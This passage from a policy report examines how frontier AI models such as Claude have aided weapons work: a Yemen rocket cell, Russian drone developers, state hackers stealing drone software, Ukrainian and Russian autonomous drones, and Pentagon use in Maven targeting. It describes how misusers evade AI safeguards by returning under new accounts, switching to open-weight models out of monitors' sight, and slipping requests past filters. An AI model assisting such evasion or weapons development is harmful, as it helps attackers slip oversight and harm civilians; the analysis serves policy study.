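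One failed launch is weak evidence about the software. Rockets fail for many reasons, and THAAD had years of failed tests too. The cell's quick return to Claude is more informative, because it suggests that the group relied on the model to diagnose faults as well as to write code. If an AI assistant can find the cause of a failure in an afternoon, it may save more time that way than by writing code, although the group would still have to build another rocket to test the diagnosis.

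How much Claude added depends on what the cell could have done without it. Anthropic notes that in all four development cases, the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Unlike Smith, the Yemen cell had people who could build and launch a rocket. It used AI in place of a specialist it was short of, or perhaps preferred not to pay. The published facts don't show whether the group could have recruited guidance programmers. Claude may have made the work possible if none were available at any price, but if the group could have recruited two or three, Claude made the work cheaper and probably faster.

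### Russian users of American models

In mid-May 2026, a small Russian team began using Claude Code to build a swarm of first-person-view attack drones. Anthropic thinks they were freelancers who did both civilian and military work and had ties to a regional university. The team claimed to have money from the Russian defence ministry and two state funding bodies, but Anthropic could not confirm this.

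They wanted drones that could share information, coordinate and finish an attack without a pilot. A small language model on board was to decide whether a drone should attack, observe or go home. The design went well beyond terminal guidance because it allowed the software to select targets, including people, and set off the explosive with no human decision.

The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flight. Anthropic's account ends in August, so the team had at most about three and a half months with Claude. That is quick progress for a few freelancers on a project with so many parts, but those parts would still have to work together on a flying aircraft, and Smith's much simpler drone crashed at that stage.

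Data may have been an even greater weakness. The team trained its target classifier on scraped Ukrainian combat footage, while Ukraine's own developers can use the Avengers archive and its separate test images. Claude could write the training program in either case, but a classifier trained on whatever footage people published will have gaps, and the team would have had trouble finding them without good test images.

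Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had by then likely fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, so these freelancers were probably not ahead of their country's arms industry. Tucker (2026) adds in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots*, published by the American outlet Defense One, that the Trump administration has not acted on the AI companies' warnings. Anthropic concluded that the drone team was not a Russian state entity, although Tucker's headline suggests a state programme.

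A different Russian case does look like the work of the state. Anthropic links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian espionage group. They used Claude at every stage of their operations, which targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system. They then spent several days reverse-engineering the system, and learned its design, its parts, their suppliers and the company's unannounced product.

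This theft may have been more valuable to Russia than the freelancers' swarm. A development kit contains software that engineers have already got working on particular hardware, including adjustments that benchmarks don't cover and beginners get wrong. If AI agents make such thefts easier, they could help a country catch up in drone vision without writing much of the software itself. They may also weaken companies whose main advantage is private code.

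Other users turned to Claude for paperwork. A purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau used it, together with software agents that operated a web browser, to draft tender documents and collect prices for about 40 items per tender. Anthropic believes the customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. In China, a user whom Anthropic links to a defence manufacturer had Claude write a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer would. According to Anthropic, this shortened the usual cycle of human review. Neither case concerned drones, but both show AI helping with the slow stages before and after programming, where the larger savings are, based on the calculations in the second chapter.

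### Who appears in the disclosures

Anthropic chose these cases because they were among the most notable it had found, and it warns that they are not typical of misuse. They therefore do not show how often people use AI for weapons work. They also include only people the company caught. A more careful group might have escaped notice, and Anthropic could not have seen one that ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

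Anthropic has an interest in how readers take these reports, which advertise its ability to catch offenders and appeared alongside news of stronger safeguards. But it gains little from admitting that its product helped to develop a guided rocket. Outsiders can't read the conversations and have to rely on Anthropic's summary. However, Anthropic saw the work as it happened, whereas governments and United Nations panels usually have to reconstruct a weapons programme from recovered hardware and public sources.

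Other AI companies have revealed less about weapons. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. Companies decide what to look for and publish, and Anthropic only began reporting conventional weapons cases this year, so the difference in reporting does not show that weapons developers prefer Claude.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier. This is consistent with Burke's trouble in 2025 and with the rising benchmark scores. The new cases may therefore reflect more capable models as well as better detection, since weapons developers had less reason to use the older models. The disclosures don't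 show how much each factor contributed.

### What account bans remove

Anthropic says it "disrupted" all of these operations, meaning that it banned every account it could link to the people involved. It found the Yemen cell and the Russian drone team through its own investigations into suspected weapons development, but does not say what first made it suspicious. It passed information about the Yemen cell to governments or companies that might act on it.

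Users who are banned from a model can still use what it has already produced for them. The Yemen cell kept its code, and it had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude or MATLAB, a commercial program that engineers commonly use for such work. The group can therefore keep testing changes to its software. However, the toolkit cannot write those changes or explain a failure whose cause it does not model. The cell has presumably lost a quick source of new code and of advice after failed tests, unless it has found another.

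The Yemen group may have quickly found a way back to Claude, as other banned users have. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that served biology researchers in countries where it does not offer Claude, and the operator was back within days. When it banned a large set of accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly switched to a second set. These cases show that banned users can return, but both operations were bigger and better organised than a rocket cell, so they don't establish that the Yemen group has done so.

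A banned user can also switch to an open-weight model. One of the Chinese weapons developers, who was building software to plan attacks on air defences, already ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. Over all nine settings of the simulated guidance test described in the last chapter, Anthropic found that software from Claude Opus 5 hit the target in 20 percent of flights, compared with 1.6 percent for the open-weight model Kimi K3 and 0.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. On that test, moving to Kimi K3 would be a large setback for a group that had been using Opus 5, but no loss for one that had been using Sonnet 5. Anthropic has not said which version of Claude the Yemen cell used for its guidance software, so outsiders can't tell how much the ban set the cell back.

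Bans also deprive investigators of information. Anthropic knows about the failed rocket test because the people who fired the rocket asked Claude about it. If they now run a model on their own computers, no AI company will see their questions. That is a reason to inform governments before closing an account, and perhaps to monitor it for a while first. But the longer the company waits, the more help the users may get with a missile, and the more finished code they keep.

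Blocking a request before the model answers avoids this problem, when it works. In both these weapons cases and Smith's project, safeguards stopped some requests but let others through. Anthropic has since added filters for work on weapons and powerful explosives. Its older biology filters restricted one researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that the researcher got much less help as a result.

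Drone software is harder to filter because it overlaps with civilian robotics. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic tied to the Russian drone team had done only ordinary freelance work, and each of the Moscow purchasing manager's requests looked mundane on its own. A filter strict enough to catch all of this would also block hobbyists, delivery companies and the defence developers whom safeguards already hamper.

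## What produced drone autonomy in Ukraine and Russia

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the largest test so far of software that helps drones find and hit targets. Both armies have built such software mainly from free vision models, combat footage and cheap chips, with soldiers reporting faults directly to engineers. Their drones could track and recognise targets before AI assistants were much help to experienced programmers. Armies can therefore develop these abilities without frontier models, although the war doesn't show how much sooner they would have done so with them.

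### Free software and combat footage in Ukraine

Ukrainian companies seldom write vision software from scratch. CSIS found that they adapt open-source models for military use. This saves time and money, which matters because operators expect to lose the aircraft. ZIR System, the module maker from the first chapter, trained its detector on publicly available data and combined it with ArduPilot, the free autopilot that Burke also used in California. The company says its software can identify targets from infantry to tanks, lock on from one kilometre away and hit within about 90 centimetres.

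The defence ministry's image archive began with video from fixed cameras along main roads. The volunteers who later became the Avengers team trained models on this video in 2022, while Russian columns were driving across northern Ukraine. It became less useful after the Russians retreated from the north and vehicles in most areas no longer moved so freely. The team turned to drone footage, in which vehicles vary more in size and appear from many angles, and had to collect and label a new set of images.

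Feedback from the front also shaped the software. Goncharuk (2025) writes in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* that Ukrainian start-ups use it to refine their systems every week, while American companies struggle to access realistic test sites. Goncharuk has an interest in the subject, as the head of a company that develops autonomous drones and an advocate of more public investment in the field, but Skydio's experience supports the point. The American company had built its older X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming crippled it in 2022. Skydio's engineers had warned of this weakness, so the failure came from the requirements. They made more than 30 trips to Ukraine over the next two years and used what they learned to design a replacement that resists jamming.

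### What guidance modules did for hit rates

The most widespread form of autonomy in Ukraine is a module that flies the last part of an attack. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with small jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A pilot whose drone has a module can select the target from outside that range. One popular system, VGI-9, also holds a drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area earlier in the flight.

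These modules are cheap. CSIS put the price of The Fourth Law's version at $50 to $100 in March 2025, while Steckler put it at $300 in August 2026. The figures may refer to different models.

CSIS estimates that they raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, which is the best-known measure of their effect. The estimate appears to rest on interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers rather than a count of flights. CSIS summarises the gain as "three to four times", which is right only if the share started at 20 percent. If it started at 10 percent, the gain would be seven- or eightfold.

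The success rate without AI also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap first-person-view drones typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* uses the higher range as its estimate for Ukrainian drones in general and quotes a forecast that AI could raise the rate to 80 percent, which would roughly double it.

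A simple calculation shows why the modules sell despite such rough evidence. If each drone has a chance p of hitting, a unit needs 1/p drones per hit on average. That is between six and seven drones at 15 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent, which is close to the drop CSIS heard about, from eight or nine drones per target to one or two. The table assumes that a module costs $300 and a drone costs $500, though the drone price is invented.

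| Illustrative case | Chance of a hit | Cost of each drone | Average cost of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no module | 15% | $500 | $3,333 |
| Skilled pilot, no module | 40% | $500 | $1,250 |
| With module, at the middle of CSIS's range | 75% | $800 | $1,067 |
| With module, at half that rate | 37.5% | $800 | $2,133 |

With an ordinary pilot, the module pays for itself even if the true figure is half of CSIS's. With a skilled pilot, it brings little gain at CSIS's figure and loses money at half of it. So the module is worth most where good pilots are scarce. Operators can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day, instead of about three months.

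A drone can also reach its target without destroying it. Soldiers expect the drone to arrive within what they call a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily a weak spot. If the radio link still works, a VGI-9 pilot can nudge the drone towards thinner armour. Without that correction, the crew may have to send another drone at the same tank, and the hit rate does not reflect this need for repeat strikes.

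Few drones had AI assistance when CSIS did its interviews. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. If the best-organised units got them first, some of the improvement may have come from their organisation rather than the AI. Steckler was still citing CSIS's estimate 17 months later, but jammers, decoys and guidance software had all changed by then, so the estimate is better evidence for early 2025 than for the present.

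### How Russia built the Molniya and the V2U

Russia's most widely used AI-equipped drones came from outside its established arms industry. Kronshtadt, which depended on government contracts, had promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021. Bondar found no evidence that the company had put a swarm into service, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

Civilian engineers and volunteers first built the Molniya drone in garages from foam, plywood and ordinary commercial electronics. The first version reportedly cost about $300. After the drone proved effective at the front, the state paid for mass production. In September 2025, Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s, compared with about 400 Lancets, an established type of attack drone that costs around $50,000.

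Every mass-produced Molniya had basic terminal guidance by the time of Bondar's study in April 2026. Like The Fourth Law's system, this guidance only follows a patch of the image, so its developers needed far less training data than they would for a detector.

ZALA Aero appears to have reused civilian software in its Lancet drone. A Lancet operator described an AI function called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. ZALA also sells software named IRRA, which its civilian drones use to inspect energy facilities and find fires. Bondar infers that the two are the same. Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one supposedly autonomous Lancet strike thought a person had been steering.

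The V2U is much more autonomous than the ordinary Molniya because its software can choose a target. It is a small attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, or more with a petrol engine. Units that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained LTE modems, which connect a device to a mobile phone network. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and a trained copy of YOLOv5, a free object detector first released in 2020.

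The missing modem is good evidence that nobody was steering those later drones, but it does not by itself show that the software chose what to attack, since a drone without a radio can also fly to fixed coordinates. The detector and the drones' reported behaviour make target selection by software much more likely. In May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after coming across vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But interceptions in June and July still turned up modems, so a person may have been able to intervene in the May attack.

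Bondar also describes six or seven V2Us flying in formation and taking evasive action after losing one of the group. They have distinctive marks painted on their wings, and Bondar infers that their cameras may use these to recognise one another. In January 2026, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of The Fourth Law, described the state of drone swarming as "overstated". His company is developing autonomous drones, so he had little reason to play the technology down.

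### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators think the drone chose its own target. They point to the lack of radio signals from the drone, a Molniya, and the others in its group of about six. The Molniyas they examined also had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator.

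The Russians had not encrypted the computers, so investigators could read their contents. They found terrain images for navigation and code specifying which kinds of objects the drone should attack. The investigators believe an operator had sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to choose a final target there, such as a propane tank.

The drone never reached that target. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths therefore seems to have been poor flying, not a detector that mistook people for something else. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the building. A person had still chosen to send the drone into a city when it could not reliably avoid buildings.

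This is stronger evidence than the V2U incident because it includes readable code, but it still comes from one side in the war. The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, but did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

Bondar told the newspaper that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. A few months earlier, Bondar had written that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if the evidence that the V2U acted alone was weaker.

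Three days before the strike, a Ukrainian specialist known as Flash said that Russian forces had already begun using an autonomous Molniya on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*. Ukrainian officials say the tests there had started in May. The ordinary Molniya had first been reported in combat two years before those tests, so Russia could add target selection to a cheap aircraft it was already making by the thousand.

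### Nvidia computers and Chinese parts

A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, about as much as the first version of the Molniya drone. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but that buyers can get one through resale markets. Ukrainian military intelligence also found a Jetson in an upgraded Shahed, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*. The agency believes that the computer lets the drone recognise targets and guide itself onto them, but the presence of a powerful chip doesn't prove that its software works.

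Bondar analysed 705 processors, memory units and sensors that could support AI, all from Russian drones in a Ukrainian database of captured parts.

| Type of part | Number in the sample | Share from companies based in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | Just under 57% |
| Memory | 122 | About 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | About 38% |

Chinese companies made fewer than 9 percent of the 705 parts, but this understates China's role. The sample leaves out motors and batteries, which are Chinese in the V2U. The shares are also based on where a manufacturer has its headquarters, not how the part reached Russia, and most restricted electronics have arrived through China and Hong Kong since 2022. The V2U has a typical mix of parts, with an American computer mounted on a Chinese circuit board.

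Ukraine's supply also depends on China, which has banned selling important drone parts to Ukraine. If either side lost its supply of small computers, a better AI assistant would do little to replace them, although it could help engineers adapt their software to a weaker chip.

Captured computers can also spread the software. CSIS reports that a competitor can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, and that Ukrainian companies encrypt their AI software to slow this down. The Russians who built the Molniya evidently did not encrypt theirs, and Ukraine now has a list of the objects the drone looks for, which should help it design decoys and decide what to hide.

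### How autonomous the war was by late 2026

Use of AI drones has grown quickly. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was yet using them at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. In July 2026, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* described autonomous attack drones "pummeling" Russian supply lines. Its example was the Hornet, made by Swift Beat, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt owns. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses another Swift Beat drone, the Bumblebee. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Bumblebee can pick out a particular target, lock on and attack with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

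People still fly most drones. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that every uncrewed system in the war needed at least one human pilot, and often a whole crew. The V2U and the autonomous Molniya seem to be exceptions, unless "pilot" includes whoever plans the mission and launches the drone. According to Meduza, armies had used machine vision at scale only for the last part of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. In September, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone operators in 2025, which suggests it did not expect software to replace them soon.

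Some units have avoided jamming without any autonomy by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable. The cable adds weight and limits range, but the pilot keeps a clear video feed and makes every decision. This method is a serious competitor to terminal guidance, and a frontier model would do little to improve it.

Ukraine's long-range drones also depended on people when CSIS studied them. The Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out as many as 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route alone, but an operator usually controlled the final approach. Each operator worked from a plan of 15 to 20 pages that other specialists had prepared.

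Policy explains part of the remaining gap. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they wanted people to keep making the decision to attack, so Ukraine's engineers may be able to build more autonomy than the country uses. Ukraine has since begun testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, according to a former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths from those tests were known by late August. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

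Even widespread autonomy would explain only part of the results at the front. In *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a podcast extract from the British defence institute RUSI, an expert credits Ukraine's better results partly to improved use of drones, but much more to better coordination between drones, infantry and artillery.

### Whether frontier models would have made a difference

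Much of this technology is older than useful AI coding assistants. YOLOv5 came out more than two years before ChatGPT, and the Avengers team began training detectors in 2022. Terminal guidance was in serial production by March 2025. The assistants of that period slowed the developers in METR's first trial, though they helped Burke with a new program. Even so, frontier models seem very unlikely to have been essential to what CSIS saw.

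It is harder to tell whether engineers used AI agents to build the later systems. Russia removed the V2U's modem in the second half of 2025 and began testing the autonomous Molniya in May 2026, when agents could already do much more. Wreckage can reveal which detector a drone carries, but not who or what wrote the code around it. At least some developers on the Russian side want this kind of help. Bondar reports that Russian developers adapt open-weight language models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military applications, and the small Russian team from the last chapter used Claude Code.

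Comparing the two countries can't settle how much access to frontier AI has mattered. Ukraine is on better terms than Russia with the American companies that make the leading closed models, yet Russia seems to have been the first to kill civilians with a drone that chose its own target. This could mean that access matters little, or only that Russia was more willing to use an unreliable weapon in a city. Some of Ukraine's most autonomous drones also come from Swift Beat, an American-owned company that can presumably buy whatever AI tools it wants, which further complicates the comparison.

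The fact that developers succeeded without frontier models also doesn't show how much faster they could have worked with them. Suppose a start-up that updates its software every week spends two days programming and five days collecting footage and flying tests. If an AI agent halved the programming time, the cycle would fall to six days, and the company could release about 61 updates a year instead of 52. The company could succeed without the agent, but with it might respond to each new Russian decoy a day earlier. Whether that day matters depends on how quickly the Russians change their decoys.

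Goncharuk writes that experts largely know the necessary techniques, and blames slow Western progress on scarce data, too few test sites, restrictive rules and companies that don't share code. His account suggests that programming is not the main obstacle. Frontier models could help most with the lack of shared code, by making it cheaper for each company to write its own version of what others keep secret.

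An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, from around March 2025, attributes Ukraine's lead over Russia in software to its larger pool of engineers, many of whom did contract work for American companies before the invasion. If that is right, skilled programmers were scarce in this war, and AI agents that can do part of their work would help most where programmers are hardest to find.

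## What the United States has gained from its access to frontier models

The clearest gain the United States has made from frontier models so far is in processing targets at headquarters. There is much less public evidence that American developers build drone autonomy faster with them. US defence and intelligence agencies have used a frontier model since 2024, and American companies make most of the others. The United States is therefore a better place to look for what such models add than Russia or Ukraine, which built most of their autonomous drones from free software, with little visible help from frontier models.

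### How American forces get frontier models

Claude was the first frontier model to run on classified US government networks (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Anthropic put it there with the help of Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting system. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. By January 2026, its terms of use were looser than those of the public version and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

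In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop ways for AI agents to carry out national security tasks. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that the Pentagon did not name the missions, though it had talked about using AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection. Drone engineering was not on that list. Because $200 million is the maximum value of each contract, the figure doesn't show how much the Pentagon has spent.

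Most military staff instead use a web portal called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal first offered Google's Gemini, then added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. It handles sensitive information but nothing classified, so an engineer could not use it to study classified test results or the code of a classified seeker. The Pentagon describes its version of ChatGPT as a tool for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

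The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the armed forces to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the Pentagon's own rules on testing, contracts and hiring, but not requirements set by law. For drones, the board could matter more than the models, because testing and contracts take much longer than programming in most weapons schedules. A waiver could save months, compared with the days saved by a better coding assistant.

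It is hard to tell whether the strategy is working. The Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote that, as of mid-August, it had not said where the projects stood. They add that a rushed evaluation can defeat its purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails learn to distrust it and work around it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

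The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers never had to consider when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon held that the law, not the supplier, should limit how it uses software it has bought. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

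Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally labelled it a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the military at most 180 days to remove Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

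Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. The government had argued that the company might access its models after delivery. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. The judge called the measures "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but she accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

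On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label. The court held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ruling leaves the exclusion in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Seventeen former officials, including Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warning that the ruling would let a government punish any contractor that fell out of favour, Vincent reports.

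The scope of the restriction on autonomous warfare matters to drone developers. Anthropic's stated reason was that Claude was not reliable enough, which is an argument against letting Claude make lethal decisions in combat. It applies less obviously to an engineer who has Claude write guidance code, tests the code and then loads it onto a drone that has no connection to Claude. The two sides seem to have argued mainly about lethal decisions, although Claude's use in writing code is what could speed up drone development.

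Changing suppliers did not free the Pentagon entirely from such limits. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI says it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but it later had to amend the agreement. Scientific American describes the amendment as a hasty addition of the surveillance limits Anthropic had wanted.

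### What the switch showed about relying on one supplier

In mid-March, while American forces were using Claude in the war against Iran, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

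By 10 September, roughly a week after the original 180 days ran out, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

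The U.S. military had built its classified AI work around one model, but replaced it in about seven months, during a war. This is evidence that no single company's model is indispensable, at least for office and intelligence work. The switch was possible because several other American companies had models good enough to take over. It would have been much harder in a country with only one such company.

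Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, with or without a dispute. He argued that the lead among AI companies changes every month, so a buyer tied to one company may end up with a model that has fallen behind. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge. He gave no measurements, and he was comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whichever version of Claude the users had before.

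The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic only limited control over its use. According to the court record, Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing its limits, which existed only in the contract. Its main leverage was the ability to withhold future versions. If a supplier withdraws, the military keeps the model it has installed but stops getting better ones, and an installed model falls behind within months.

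Software that a model has already written is safer still from the loss of a supplier. If engineers used Claude to write a navigation program in 2025, that program still works as well as it did before, just as the rocket cell in Yemen kept its code after Anthropic cut off the cell's access. Losing the supplier slows the next update but doesn't affect drones already in service. Finished code might still cause trouble in procurement, because defence contractors had sold the government products built with varying amounts of help from Claude, and they may have to work out whether the ban covers those too.

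Contractors may have lost more than the Pentagon did, because they write most of the autonomy software. Ten start-ups that work with the Pentagon stopped using Claude for defence projects within days and began looking for a replacement, according to an investor quoted in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome told contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. The damage may be small, because changing a coding assistant is far easier than rebuilding Maven. Its size depends on how much better Claude was for contractors' work than the next-best tool, and almost none of the controlled experiments compared leading models in that way.

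A state can lose privileged access to a model when rivals copy or steal it, but in this episode the United States cut itself off from one of its own best models over two clauses in a contract. But the judge in San Francisco noted that in late August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

### Maven and the speed of targeting

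The most striking figures for what a frontier model has done for American forces come from Maven. The system has been in development since 2017, but for most of that time it used computer vision, narrower software that finds objects in images. Palantir added frontier models only recently. The figures in the first three rows below are from Steckler, who reports them from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the US government. The last two rows are from the war with Iran.

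| What is counted | Number per day |
|---|---|
| Targets processed before computer vision | Under 100 |
| Targets processed with computer vision | 1,000 |
| Targets processed with computer vision and Claude | 5,000 |
| Targets that Maven's users generated and ranked on the first day of the war | About 1,000 |
| Targets struck, on average, over the first 38 days | About 340 |

Computer vision increased the rate more than tenfold, and Claude increased it another fivefold by streamlining the operators' workflow. This plausibly means that Claude read reports, filled in forms and passed each case to the next person, all tasks that language models do well.

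These figures measure staff work. A target counts as processed when people at a headquarters have finished with it, whether or not anyone then attacks it. The figures don't include how many people did the work, how much checking each target received or how many targets were mistakes. They also come from an official whose agency has a stake in the programme. Kane and Chaudhry take the figure of 5,000 from a book about Maven, which may well rely on the same source.

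The bottom row of the table is the 13,000 targets that American forces struck divided by 38 days. It suggests that the gain from Claude was larger than the military could use. With computer vision alone, staff could already process about three times as many targets a day as American forces struck on average, and about as many as they produced on the first and presumably busiest day. Beyond that point, the number of aircraft, crews and munitions probably limited the strikes, and faster target processing does not increase that number.

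The comparison is rough. Staff may have to process several possible targets for each one they approve, in which case the extra capacity was not wasted. Faster processing could also help against a mobile missile launcher that will be gone in an hour, even if the number of strikes stays the same. Steckler does credit AI systems with a significant increase in the speed and scale of the airstrikes.

He finds no sign that this brought strategic success. He compares it with Vietnam, where American forces flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties and the count proved a notoriously poor measure of whether they were winning. Claude reportedly also played a part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but its exact role is unclear.

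Speed may reduce accuracy. Kane and Chaudhry point out that language models give fluent recommendations with exact coordinates, which can lead tired officers to approve them without checking them properly. They cite a 2025 test in which frontier models answered 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions falsely. Newer models may do much better, but upgrades will not remove people's tendency to defer to a machine that sounds confident.

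The fivefold gain does not carry over to building drones, which involves collecting new footage and waiting for test ranges. Claude sped up work that people using Maven were already doing on computers. If Maven's rate has stayed around 5,000 since the move to other models, the gain came from having any good language model, and access to one particular model mattered little.

### Coding by military staff and defence firms

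The most detailed first-hand account of an American serviceman coding with AI comes from Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineering officer who has built more than 60 applications for the fleet. *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI* (Lavelle, 2025) describes a request from an aviator on the P-8, a plane that hunts submarines, for a tool to plan flight schedules during searches for a moving submarine. This planning occupied a couple of officers in a squadron every day.

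The request arrived at 9:04 a.m., and by 12:40 p.m. Lavelle had sent back a working program. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all of its more than 5,000 lines. He says even a basic version of such a program used to take him a couple of weeks. If that means 80 hours of work, AI made him about 22 times as fast.

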